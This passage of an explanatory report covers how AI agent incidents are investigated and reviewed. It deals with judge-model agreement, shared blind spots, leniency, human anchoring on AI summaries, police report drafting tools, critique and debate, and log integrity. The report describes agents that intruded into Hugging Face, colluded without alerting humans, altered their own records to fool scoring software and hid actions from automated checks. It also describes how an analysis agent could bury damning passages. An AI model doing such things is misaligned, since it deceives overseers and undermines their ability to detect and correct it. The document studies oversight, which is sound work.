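MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares models' judgments with a small set of expert answers, which neither METR nor Anthropic had. The tracker uses a model to sort reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents, classified them separately, and then agreed on a final answer for each question. The researchers compared eight models with those final answers. Their human baseline was how often the two reviewers had agreed before discussing their answers.

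| Question | Ratings | Results with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| How severe was each of ten kinds of harm? | 100 | Several models matched or beat the human baseline. |
| What caused the harm? | 30 | All eight models beat it. |
| Which of seven risk areas did it involve? | 10 | Most models were close to it. |
| Which of 24 narrower areas? | 10 | The strongest models were slightly below it. |
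| What is the risk level under the EU AI Act? | 10 | Four of the eight models agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. |

For severity and the EU risk level, the researchers used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

kappa = 1 − (sum of squared differences between the ratings ÷ sum expected by chance)

Ratings of 2 and 3 for the same item add 1 to the sum, while ratings of 1 and 4 add 9. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two reviewers' agreement with each other was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU risk level, so the human baseline was fairly low.

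The baseline may also make the models look better than they are, because it measures how often the reviewers agree with each other, while the models are compared with the agreed answers. Suppose two reviewers each get eight of ten incidents right but miss different ones, so they agree on only six. A model that gets seven right would beat the baseline while doing worse than either reviewer.

MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning on the EU question, especially where the models had disagreed with the experts, and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on every question. But the researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them, so the model may do worse on new cases. They plan to set aside other incidents for future checks. Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent model,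 giving the same answer in 94% of repeated ratings, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5. Consistent ratings make trends easier to follow, though a model can still repeat the same mistake.

### Do related models share blind spots?

Critics of investigations like METR's argue that a model has a conflict of interest when it reports on itself or a closely related model. They claim that related models miss the same things, prefer one another's writing, judge one another leniently, and might deliberately cover for one another.

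Shared blind spots would weaken any second opinion. Suppose each of two analysis agents misses 20% of the important facts. The chance that both miss a given fact is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that one agent misses it and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| Correlation between misses | Facts that both agents miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
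| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

The second agent would recover four fifths of the facts the first one missed if their errors were unrelated, and none if their errors were identical. The review of the commit message was even less helpful, because the second analysis agent moved further from the correct reading.

That is only one example, and nobody has measured the correlation for incident reports. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from a study of how nine small models judge summaries. The two larger Gemma models had similar preferences, as did the two Llama models. But models from different developers also resembled each other in some comparisons, so a shared developer isn't the only possible source of shared errors.

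### Do models prefer AI-written text?

Fang and colleagues asked the models to choose between a human-written summary and an AI-written one, each about 100 words long. They collected more than 94,000 judgments on news stories and other articles. Many models favor whichever summary comes first or last, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if the model chose the same summary both times.

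The models rarely chose the human summary. For all but the smallest model, the preference for AI summaries was stronger when the two summaries shared fewer words and phrases. When the summaries were very similar, the models mostly chose by position, favoring either the first or the last one.

The study provides weaker evidence that models favor summaries written by models from the same family. The largest Gemma model and a model from Mistral, another developer, showed similar preferences for summaries written by the smallest Gemma model. If belonging to the same family were the main cause, the largest Gemma model should have shown a stronger preference. But Fang and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which models recognized and favored their own output, so both effects may exist.

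The AI summaries may also have been better. The study didn't ask people which summaries they preferred, so it can't separate bias from good judgment. The judges were small models, with at most about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior), so a frontier model might not show the same preference.

The safest conclusion for incident reports is that a judge model shouldn't choose between a human draft and an AI draft without a person checking its reasons. The result is much weaker evidence about METR's problem, because preferring a style of writing is different from excusing an attack.

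### Are models lenient toward other models?

The commit message is the clearest evidence of leniency, and the remark about "normal authorial discretion" in Claude's review could be a mild example too. But other evidence counts against a general tendency toward leniency. When MIT's eight models got the EU risk level wrong, they rated it too low in 57% of cases and too high in 43%, which the researchers didn't consider a strong bias. Sol itself was often stricter than people when it graded agents in the Sauron system described earlier.

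The type of task may explain the difference. In MIT's test and in Sauron, the models answered specific questions using written criteria. METR's analysis agents had to read an agent's reasoning at length and write a narrative of it, which gave them more opportunity to adopt that agent's point of view. If so, giving an analysis agent specific questions would help more than replacing it with another model.

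It is also unclear whether leniency has anything to do with being related. Sol might have been equally lenient toward a human hacker whose private notes it had read. In a fair test, models from two developers would rate the severity of incidents involving both developers' agents. The scores below are invented and use a five-point scale.

| Analyst | Incidents involving A's agents | Incidents involving B's agents |
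|---|---|---|
| Developer A's model | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Developer B's model | 3.5 | 3.1 |

leniency toward relatives = average rating of the other developer's agents − average rating of its own developer's agents

The difference here is 3.35 − 2.95, or 0.4 points. The comparison remains fair even if one model is harsher overall or one developer's agents behaved worse, because either would change both averages equally. Rerunning the test without the agents' reasoning would show how much of the leniency comes from reading their excuses.

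### Could an analysis agent collude?

The Hugging Face incident makes deliberate collusion seem more plausible. The agents often helped one another with no benefit to their own tasks, and some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did. One reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that reporting exposed credentials was "not my task".

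An analysis agent is in a different position, because reporting misbehavior is its task. The agents also occasionally restrained one another. When one proposed emailing a researcher to get access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security). METR found that the agents tried to hide their actions almost entirely from automated checks and very rarely from people.

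That last finding is partly circular, because it relies on searches by the analysis agents whose honesty is in question. OpenAI's researchers had a similar impression, and their monitoring had found nothing notable by then, but they were examining their own company's models.

The investigators noticed no lies, but this is reassuring only if they had a good chance of noticing any. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that Sol had misled them on purpose. If they had a 90% chance of catching it, finding nothing would reduce the probability to about 1%. If they had only a 20% chance, the probability would fall only to about 8%.

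A colluding analysis agent could hide misbehavior without inventing anything, by giving a damning passage a low rating in the second step of a search. A person would then probably never see that passage. The best check is to have people read random passages that the agent rated as unimportant or left off its list, since checking only the passages it recommends would miss this kind of deception.

### Using another developer's model

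The most obvious remedy is to replace Sol with another company's model. This would remove one reason for favoritism, and two unrelated models are less likely to make the same errors or cover for the same agents. But both might still prefer AI-written text, and a rival's model could have its own biases. No published test shows how much switching models would improve an incident investigation.

A developer may also refuse to send raw transcripts to a competitor, especially if they reveal how it trains its models. Safety filters can interfere when a model reads about cyberattacks. METR's investigators had this problem with Sol until OpenAI gave them access without those filters, and a second company would have to agree to do the same for its own model.

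An openly available model could avoid both problems, because investigators can run it on the developer's own computers. In MIT's test, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the two strongest models under the original instructions. But sorting ten incident reports is far easier than analyzing millions of tokens of an agent's reasoning, so investigators would first have to test such a model on transcripts that people had already read.

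A second model can read a random sample of the transcripts instead of repeating the whole investigation. At the same rate as METR's analysis, reading a tenth of them would cost about $40,000. Both models should get the same transcripts and the same specific questions, and neither should see the other's answers, because Claude's repeated reviews show how easily one report can shape the next. People can then read the passages on which the models disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree.

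## How AI-written reports affect the people who review them

The checks described so far leave the final decision to a person, who has usually read the report before seeing any of the log. Two habits of judgment make it risky to read the report first.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a first impression when later evidence should move us further. It can happen whether a person or an AI wrote the report. For example, a reviewer might read that an agent "completed a cleanup with minor data loss" and provisionally rate the incident 2 out of 5, then raise the rating to 3 after reading the log. A colleague who started with the log might have given it a 4.

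Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. A reviewer with this bias may accept a false claim that the agent restored every account, or overlook the closed alert because the report doesn't mention it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, cite research in which people followed AI advice even when it conflicted with their own assessment and with expert advice.

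### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave an early warning in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce the kinds of answers people rate highly. The researchers used it to train a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about stories and argue for its answers. They then gave 35 evaluators three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was right. The evaluators could consult the story, but reading all of its roughly 5,000 tokens would have taken about 15 minutes.

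The training made the model more persuasive but hardly more accurate. Evaluators approved 41% of its answers before training and 65% after, on questions it got wrong both times. A second version of the training raised the figure from 47% to 70%. Evaluators noticed that the trained model selected or invented evidence for its wrong answers.

In a similar experiment with computer programs, approval of wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points. The student evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, and the trained model learned to write programs that passed such tests without being fully correct. A reviewer who always spot-checks the same easy claims could likewise approve reports that get those claims right but contain errors elsewhere.

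In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll argue that flaws in the original study's setup caused much of the effect it reported. The training software cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions. The system that scored its answers didn't see the stories, so the model could earn a high score only by sounding right. When the critics fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators.

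The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. But the evaluators, who had too little time to read the source, still accepted more wrong answers when the model argued for them better. A reviewer given a long log and a fluent report is in much the same position.

### Reading the summary before the evidence

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes a more recent experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search results on four disputed topics. Those who saw an AI summary ended up closer to its position than those who saw none, both in their attitudes and in the policies they supported.

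Wang and colleagues tested whether the order of reading matters. They showed 278 people descriptions of four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants then read either an AI summary of customer reviews and then four of the reviews, or the reviews and then the summary. After each step they rated the product on a five-point scale. The researchers had rewritten real summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, so a summary could agree with the reviews or contradict them.

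The study's statistical model implies the following average shifts toward the summary's view of the product.

| AI summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Positive | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

A negative summary changed people's opinions more than twice as much when they read it first as when they read it second. Positive summaries had little effect in either order, perhaps because the product descriptions had already made a good impression. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second, and when the summary and reviews conflicted, people tended to side with the reviews.

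Participants also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 16% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. A reviewer who sincerely says they ignored an AI-written summary may therefore be wrong.

These results are partly encouraging for incident review, since reading the original evidence could overcome a misleading first impression. But four product reviews take only a minute or two to read, while a log may have thousands of entries. Wang and colleagues also cite a finding that people who see an AI summary in search results are less likely to click on the links below it. Reviewers who read an AI-written incident report might likewise not open the logs.

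A polished style may add to the problem. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who edited scientific abstracts were more confident in their edits when an AI had written the starting text, largely because they found it easier to read. But when the editors didn't know who had written the starting text, reviewers were about equally likely to accept abstracts edited from AI and human text.

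### A better display that mainly raised confidence

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to incident review, in which people checked the work of a web-browsing agent. They ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company.

The first used an existing display, which listed the agent's steps alongside screenshots. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated the youth price after failing to find it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a record showing that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, when the cart contained two.

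The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so these gaps are only suggestive. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Reviewers of a postmortem could easily make the same mistake, because it also presents events as a sensible sequence of steps.

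For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist. Each item linked to the relevant part of the agent's record and had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

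| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognize one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved time but didn't help participants recognize more wrong answers. All of the gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people using the old display had rejected. With the old display, participants were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. That difference disappeared with the new display, so lower confidence was no longer a sign of a mistake. The numbers are small, and participants could use a browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the displays.

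The check marks are a likely cause. The researchers set them by hand according to the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green mark. Participants may have mistaken these marks for independent confirmation. An incident report with a "verified" label beside each claim could have the same effect unless the label shows who checked the claim and against which log entry. An organization choosing a review tool should plant errors in test reports and count how many its reviewers find, because asking how confident they feel could favor the wrong tool.

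Reviewers may also become less attentive over time. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a small study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what their AI assistant had produced.

### Police officers who sign a machine's draft

Police reports are a clear example of people taking responsibility for a text that a machine drafted. Axon, a company that makes body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One for writing them. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, describe how it works:

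1. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera.
2. The officer enters basic details, such as the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest.
3. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family writes a first draft of the narrative.
4. The officer fills in blanks, edits the text and confirms under oath that it is accurate.

Axon's *Study Overview* includes a sample draft about a traffic stop, with a blank for the officer's "justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation". The software can also insert deliberate errors for the officer to find and remove. Associated Press (2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant who used the tool after searching for suspects with his dog for nearly an hour. The report would normally have taken him 30 to 45 minutes to write.

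The audio leaves out much of what happens. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, told reporters that if officers "saw something but didn't say it", the camera wouldn't pick it up. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, the police department taught officers to say aloud what they were doing and seeing so that the drafts would be more detailed. So the tool changed how officers behaved at the scene as well as how they wrote their reports.

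### Does the tool save time or improve the reports?

Early users reported large time savings. A sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, told Police Magazine that the department spent 82% less time writing reports. KQED reported a smaller drop for the same department, from 23 minutes per report to eight, or about 65%. Officers in Campbell, California, estimated that they saved about 50 hours in their first month.

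Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, expected the tool to save time but told Proof News in *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that the 82% figure seemed "flimsy" because it relied on officers' own estimates. His team tested the tool in Manchester, New Hampshire, where they randomly assigned 42 officers to use it and 43 to write reports as usual. Records software timed 755 reports from opening to submission.

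Adams and colleagues found no significant difference in writing time, and a comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year gave the same result. Reports in Manchester had taken an average of 55 minutes, so an 82% reduction would have saved about 45 minutes each. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a saving of as little as ten minutes. The trial can't rule out a smaller saving, or a larger one in a department with different kinds of cases, but it is much better evidence than the officers' estimates.

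The evidence on quality is mixed. An article by the ACLU, a civil-liberties organization that opposes the technology, describes a study in which 92 senior officers rated 80 police reports, including 20 drafted with the AI tool Draft One. The officers had an average of 22 years' experience approving reports, but they couldn't tell which reports AI had drafted. They rated the AI-assisted reports no better overall and significantly worse on accuracy. The estimated difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

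That result deserves some caution. If there were no real effect, a difference as large as the one for accuracy would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Because the raters scored five qualities, finding a difference this large in one of them by chance wouldn't be very surprising. The score also measured how accurate the reports seemed to the raters, not how many errors they contained.

Axon's own study reached a more favorable conclusion. According to Axon's *Draft One* overview, 24 experts who didn't know how each report had been written rated the AI-assisted ones better for terminology and coherence, and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The overview doesn't give a result for accuracy, which matters most to a court.

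### The frog in Heber City

The best-known error, which is also the least typical, happened in Heber City, Utah. According to OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah*, the software picked up a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. The entry states that the sentence got into an official report, but the entry is AI-generated, so that detail would need checking against the police file.

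Any officer who read the draft would notice the frog. If the film had included a man shouting that he had a gun, the draft might have attributed the threat to the suspect, and an officer in a hurry could easily have missed the error. In incident reports too, the most dangerous errors are the plausible ones, such as a false statement that a password had expired or that someone had made a repair.

### Can officers be expected to check?

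In *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers* (2025), Jay Stanley of the ACLU argues that many police officers won't review AI-written drafts properly, because errors are rare enough to "lull people into complacency" and careful checking uses up the time the tool is supposed to save. He accuses Axon of selling the tool as a way to save time while leaving officers to take the blame if they save that time by skipping the checks.

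Stanley compares this to the American B-17 bombers of the Second World War. More than 400 of them crashed on landing in nearly identical ways, and investigators blamed the pilots. A psychologist then discovered that the levers for the wheels and the wing flaps were close together and looked the same. Giving the handles different shapes almost eliminated the crashes. He argues that a safe system has to allow for tired people in a hurry, and that telling them to be careful isn't enough.

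The ACLU also worries that a draft could contaminate an officer's memory. The stakes are higher here than in other cases of anchoring because the officer is a witness. If the officer reads the draft before recalling the event independently, it may later be impossible to distinguish what the officer remembers from what the draft said.

Axon and its customers reply that the old system has drawbacks too. Axon (2025) cites understaffed departments, slow response times and burnout, and notes that an officer must review and approve every report. One officer in Lafayette, Indiana, said that people join the police "to make an impact, not to type reports". The Fort Collins sergeant said the drafts included statements and actions that officers might have overlooked. This is plausible, since a transcript preserves exact words better than memory does.

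The disagreement is largely about whether officers review the drafts, which departments could measure by planting errors in them. Planted nonsense shows only whether somebody read the text, so a better test would be a plausible error, such as a wrong street name, which would show whether the officer checked the draft against the recording or memory. The software would have to remove any planted errors the officer missed before the report became official. The ACLU complains that departments often don't use Axon's existing safeguards, so those departments would first need to turn them on.

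Reviewing an AI-written postmortem is probably harder than reviewing an AI-written police report. The police officer was at the scene and can recognize a false statement from memory, but an engineer who reviews an agent's overnight work may have seen only the report.

### Hochstein's case against AI-written incident reports

Hochstein, who writes about reliability in software operations, objects to AI authorship even when someone reviews the result. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026), he argues that engineers can test an AI-written program or see whether a repair proposed by an AI ends an outage, but incident reports have no such safeguard. A report with the wrong explanation may look as good as a correct one, and the consequences may not appear for months.

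Hochstein also argues that engineers learn by writing. Explaining an incident in their own words shows them where their understanding is vague and whether the explanation fits the evidence. When a model writes the report, it may invent a connection between two systems or miss one that mattered. An engineer who only reads the report may find it convincing and never do the work that would have exposed the mistake. Hochstein adds that the model won't talk to the people involved, and that other people will probably use AI to summarize its reports.

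He accepts that collecting the material for a good report takes a lot of tedious work, and he doesn't object to AI doing it. In the ten-line log, for example, a model could match each alert to the actions before it and list the accounts that are still missing. A person would still have to explain why the deletion happened.

Kramer and colleagues report that Google's analysts had often found fault with AI summaries of security incidents, but that the results were better when analysts edited the AI drafts. Two other analysts compared the edited drafts with summaries that people had written at the time of the incidents. They preferred the edited drafts in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%), preferred the original summaries in 17, and rated the two about equal in the other 17.

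This suggests that someone editing an AI draft can produce a better text than someone working alone. But the original authors may have been busier than the volunteers in the experiment, and the edited drafts were longer, which may have made them look more complete. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance. The summaries were only a few sentences long, so the result may not apply to postmortems of complicated failures.

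The comparison also doesn't measure what analysts learned from writing the summaries. One analyst in the study valued the writing because it "forces me to zoom out of the details of a case", which helped the analyst confirm that the investigation had answered its original questions and that everything made sense. About a quarter of the AI drafts changed by less than 1% during editing. Those drafts may have been good, but it is hard to know how much thought reviewers gave them before approving them.

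Hochstein's claim that a report has no test is slightly too strong. A checker can compare the report's statements with the log, and engineers can sometimes test a proposed cause by recreating the failure. If a report says the agent used the password from the configuration file, they could try that password on a copy of the production database. If it didn't work, the explanation would be wrong. But somebody has to choose to run such a test, whereas a broken program usually fails visibly.

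A company could also test the argument about learning by randomly assigning engineers either to write a postmortem or to edit an AI draft, then asking them a month later to predict how the same system would fail under new conditions. Until someone runs this test, a cautious compromise is to let AI assemble the timeline and have an engineer write the explanation before seeing the model's version. The engineer can then compare the two explanations and investigate any differences.

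### Critiques from a second model

Another model can help reviewers by pointing out flaws in a report. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to criticize short summaries that answered questions about a text. People who saw the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

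The same approach could expose omissions in an incident report. A critic with access to the ten-line log could write, "The report omits the agent's note that the password was probably for production (line 4)," which the reviewer can check in seconds.

The texts in that experiment were much shorter than most agents' logs, so a critic might miss the important entry just as the report's author did. Critics can also raise false alarms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found that models caught more errors in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported errors that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many real errors as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. A critic's comments should therefore cite log lines, and the reviewer should check those lines before acting on the comments.

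### Debate with verified quotations

In a debate, two people or models argue for opposite answers, each trying to expose the other's errors, and a judge decides between them. In the 2023 study *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser, who may have been arguing for the wrong answer.

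Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, the scoring system read one side's argument without the story or any verified quotations, and the model learned to sound convincing. That strategy is less likely to work when the model faces an opponent and the judge can confirm quotations.

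Later in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran a broader test with models as judges, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. On every kind of task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned a random side. They also did better with debate than on their own when they couldn't read the source text, but results for that comparison were mixed on other tasks.

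Incident reviewers often can't read the whole source either, so debate may suit them. For the ten-line log, two models could debate whether the agent had any warning that it was about to change production. One would quote line 4, and the other would have little evidence to counter it. The reviewer would then learn about line 4, which the agent's final message had left out.

Debate is harder to apply to other parts of a review. Every question in these experiments had a known right answer, which a question like how serious an incident was does not have. Someone also has to think of the question, and the judge won't learn about a relevant log entry if neither debater finds it. Debate therefore seems best for settling specific factual disputes about a report after other checks have identified them.

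### Reading part of the log first

The simplest aid is for reviewers to read part of the log and write down a provisional severity rating before opening the report. If they then change the rating, they should be able to name the log entry that justifies the change. If their only reason is that the report sounded reassuring, they should keep the first rating.

The product experiment supports this approach, because the AI summaries had much less influence on people who had already read the reviews. But it doesn't show that the approach works for logs, which are longer and harder to understand. A report's wording may also influence reviewers who have already seen the evidence, as it did in the Super Bowl experiment.

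The choice of excerpt can also bias reviewers, because the first entries they read can anchor their judgment. Someone who read only lines 1, 5 and 6 of the ten-line log would start with too harsh a view, because the restoration comes in line 7. A fixed rule for choosing entries is safer than letting the report's author choose. For example, the reviewer could always read the operator's instructions, every deletion and alert, the agent's notes just before each deletion, and the last recorded state of whatever the agent damaged. In the ten-line log, that would include all six material entries.

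## Whether the log is complete, genuine and open to reviewers

Every check described so far compares a report with a log, so an incomplete or altered log can make any of them give the wrong result. If the agent's note that the password was probably for production were missing from the ten-line log, a report that left out the warning would score no lower on coverage. If somebody had edited line 6 to read 12 accounts instead of 312, a checker would mark the false figure as supported and the true one as contradicted.

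A log is complete if it records everything relevant that happened. It has integrity if nobody has forged or altered its entries. Reviewers also need to be able to read it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is unusually informative about completeness and integrity, because the investigators tested their own evidence and published the results.

### Gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts

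Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some seemed to stop early. Others had gaps because a reset had returned the agent's workspace to an earlier state and erased the record of its latest actions. METR estimated that resets had erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the message board.

A reset also erased the agent's memory of that period. One agent saw messages on the board that it had evidently written, and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. Its self-report could have omitted those messages and still been honest.

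The transcripts also lacked the times of individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the times with the time and computing power available. The order of the entries is usually enough within one transcript, but an investigator needs times to tell which of several hundred agents did something first. When OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions, METR's estimates were right to within a few minutes.

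Even a clock error of a few minutes can matter, though. If the ten-line log's entry for closing the alert had come from a separate system whose clock was five minutes off, a reviewer might not be able to tell whether the agent closed the alert before or after it restored the 290 accounts.

Some evidence lay outside METR's two main sources because the agents also communicated in other ways, including through files shared on outside services. METR's searches suggested that these other channels carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

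The agreed scope also limited the record, since a log can be almost complete for the agreed dates and still miss what happened before and after them. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week of that period. According to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May, and they continued to break into the company's own systems after July 13.

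### Tracing messages from one record to another

Reviewers can't measure what is missing from a log by reading that log alone. METR could measure it because it had two records of the same events. The copy of the message board came from the storage system where agents posted, and the transcripts came from the software that recorded each agent's run. Every message on the board should therefore match an action in some transcript.

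The investigators drew 100 messages at random, leaving out fragments of files, and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more, it identified an agent that had probably written the message, or a script that had sent it, but not the action. It found no author for the remaining message.

From this, METR concluded that agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of that activity. These estimates are sensible, but 93 exact matches in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

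The investigators had already found a much larger gap with the same method. On their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They sampled messages, picked out the 15 that concerned the attack, and could trace only three to an author in that collection. OpenAI later found authors for six of the 15. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

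OpenAI responded by providing 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR already had some of them. The investigators learned only then that agents had altered some of their own records. METR had warned in its earlier draft that important events might be missing, but a report based on those 285 transcripts could have passed every claim check while leaving out one of the main findings.

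Tracing would not reveal that an agent was missing if it had attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board, because that agent would appear in neither record. The investigators also relied on an analysis agent to do the matching, and it may have made mistakes.

The two records also have to be independent, because somebody who can change both can make them agree. By July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it, which would have made it fairly easy to delete messages. METR thinks they are unlikely to have done so, since they had little reason to and none of the attempts it saw had succeeded, but it had no transcripts from those last days.

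A company could run a similar test on a more ordinary incident. Most databases can keep their own record of changes, which an investigator could compare with the agent's transcript. If the database recorded 4,500 deleted rows and the transcript accounted for only 4,120, the investigator would need to find out who deleted the other 380.

### Altered records

Agents had deliberately altered records of their tool use in about 7% of the transcripts, and every case METR found was a small and obvious test. The agents were trying to fool the scoring software, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts.

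The known alterations probably didn't distort METR's account much, but investigators are less likely to find more skillful ones. METR looked for subtler cases and found none. It argues that agents would have had to progress a long way from these tests to tampering that left no trace, and that some intermediate cases should have turned up. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the search being able to recognize such cases, and METR knows that the search missed some of the simple ones.

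An altered record is worse for a reviewer than a missing one, because it can make a false claim look supported, while a missing record only leaves a claim unsettled.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The most basic safeguard is to record an agent's actions with software that the agent can't control. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents edited log files inside their own workspaces, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR used, which a separate mechanism had produced. The separation has to cover the whole path from the action to the log. If an agent can interfere with the information before it reaches the recorder, even a well-protected recorder can store a false entry.

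The software that records the log can also have flaws. METR reports that one of its staff, with Anthropic's cooperation, spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Companies should probably test the systems that produce their logs before they need the logs as evidence.

Append-only storage also protects the log, because software can add entries but not change or delete old ones. If an entry is wrong, somebody has to add a correction, and a reader can see both. But a storage administrator can often switch this rule off, so reviewers also need a way to detect changes.

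### How a hash chain reveals a later edit

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and even a small change almost always gives a different one. A hash chain calculates a code for each log entry from that entry and the code before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry i, h_i is its code and H is the hash function. Each code depends on the previous one, so changing an entry affects every code after it.

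Ordinary arithmetic can show the idea. This example represents three entries from the ten-line log by their main numbers: 4,120 deleted rows, 312 customer accounts in the alert, and 290 restored accounts. The starting code is h_0 = 1. To get each new code, we multiply the previous code by 31, add the entry's number, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The first code is the remainder of 31 + 4,120 = 4,151, which is 163.

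Now suppose that somebody later changes 312 to 12.

| Entry | Original code | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes 4,120 rows. | 163 | 163 |
| The alert counts 312 accounts (edited to 12). | 380 | 80 |
| The agent restores 290 accounts. | 106 | 776 |

An auditor who had saved the last code, 106, would recalculate the chain, get 776 and know that the log had changed. If the auditor had saved all three codes, they could also see that the first mismatch is at the alert.

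This toy function is easy to fool. Changing 312 to 1,309 would leave every code the same, because the difference is 997. Cryptographers design real hash functions, such as SHA-256, so that nobody can feasibly find a replacement like that.

Even with a good hash function, somebody who controls the whole log could edit an entry and recalculate all the later codes, or cut off the last few entries, and the chain would still look consistent. The operator therefore has to send the latest code regularly to somebody outside its control, such as an auditor. If it does this every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of the log without being caught.

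A chain can't prove that an entry was true when the software recorded it, or that the log is complete. If the agent's warning never reached the recorder, the codes would still link the recorded entries with no sign of a gap. Investigators still need a second record, like METR's copy of the message board, to look for events that the log never captured.

### What investigators need to see

Ezell and colleagues point out that most incident reporting relies on public information, which leaves out sensitive but useful evidence such as an agent's visible reasoning or browser history. They name three kinds of material that can help explain an incident: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. They recommend that developers and companies that deploy agents keep this information and give it to investigators on request.

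For the ten-line log, the documentation might show whether the developer had trained the agent to ask before using a new password. Information about the database tool would show whether it required confirmation before deleting thousands of rows. Without this information, investigators could work out what the agent did but would struggle to explain why nothing stopped it.

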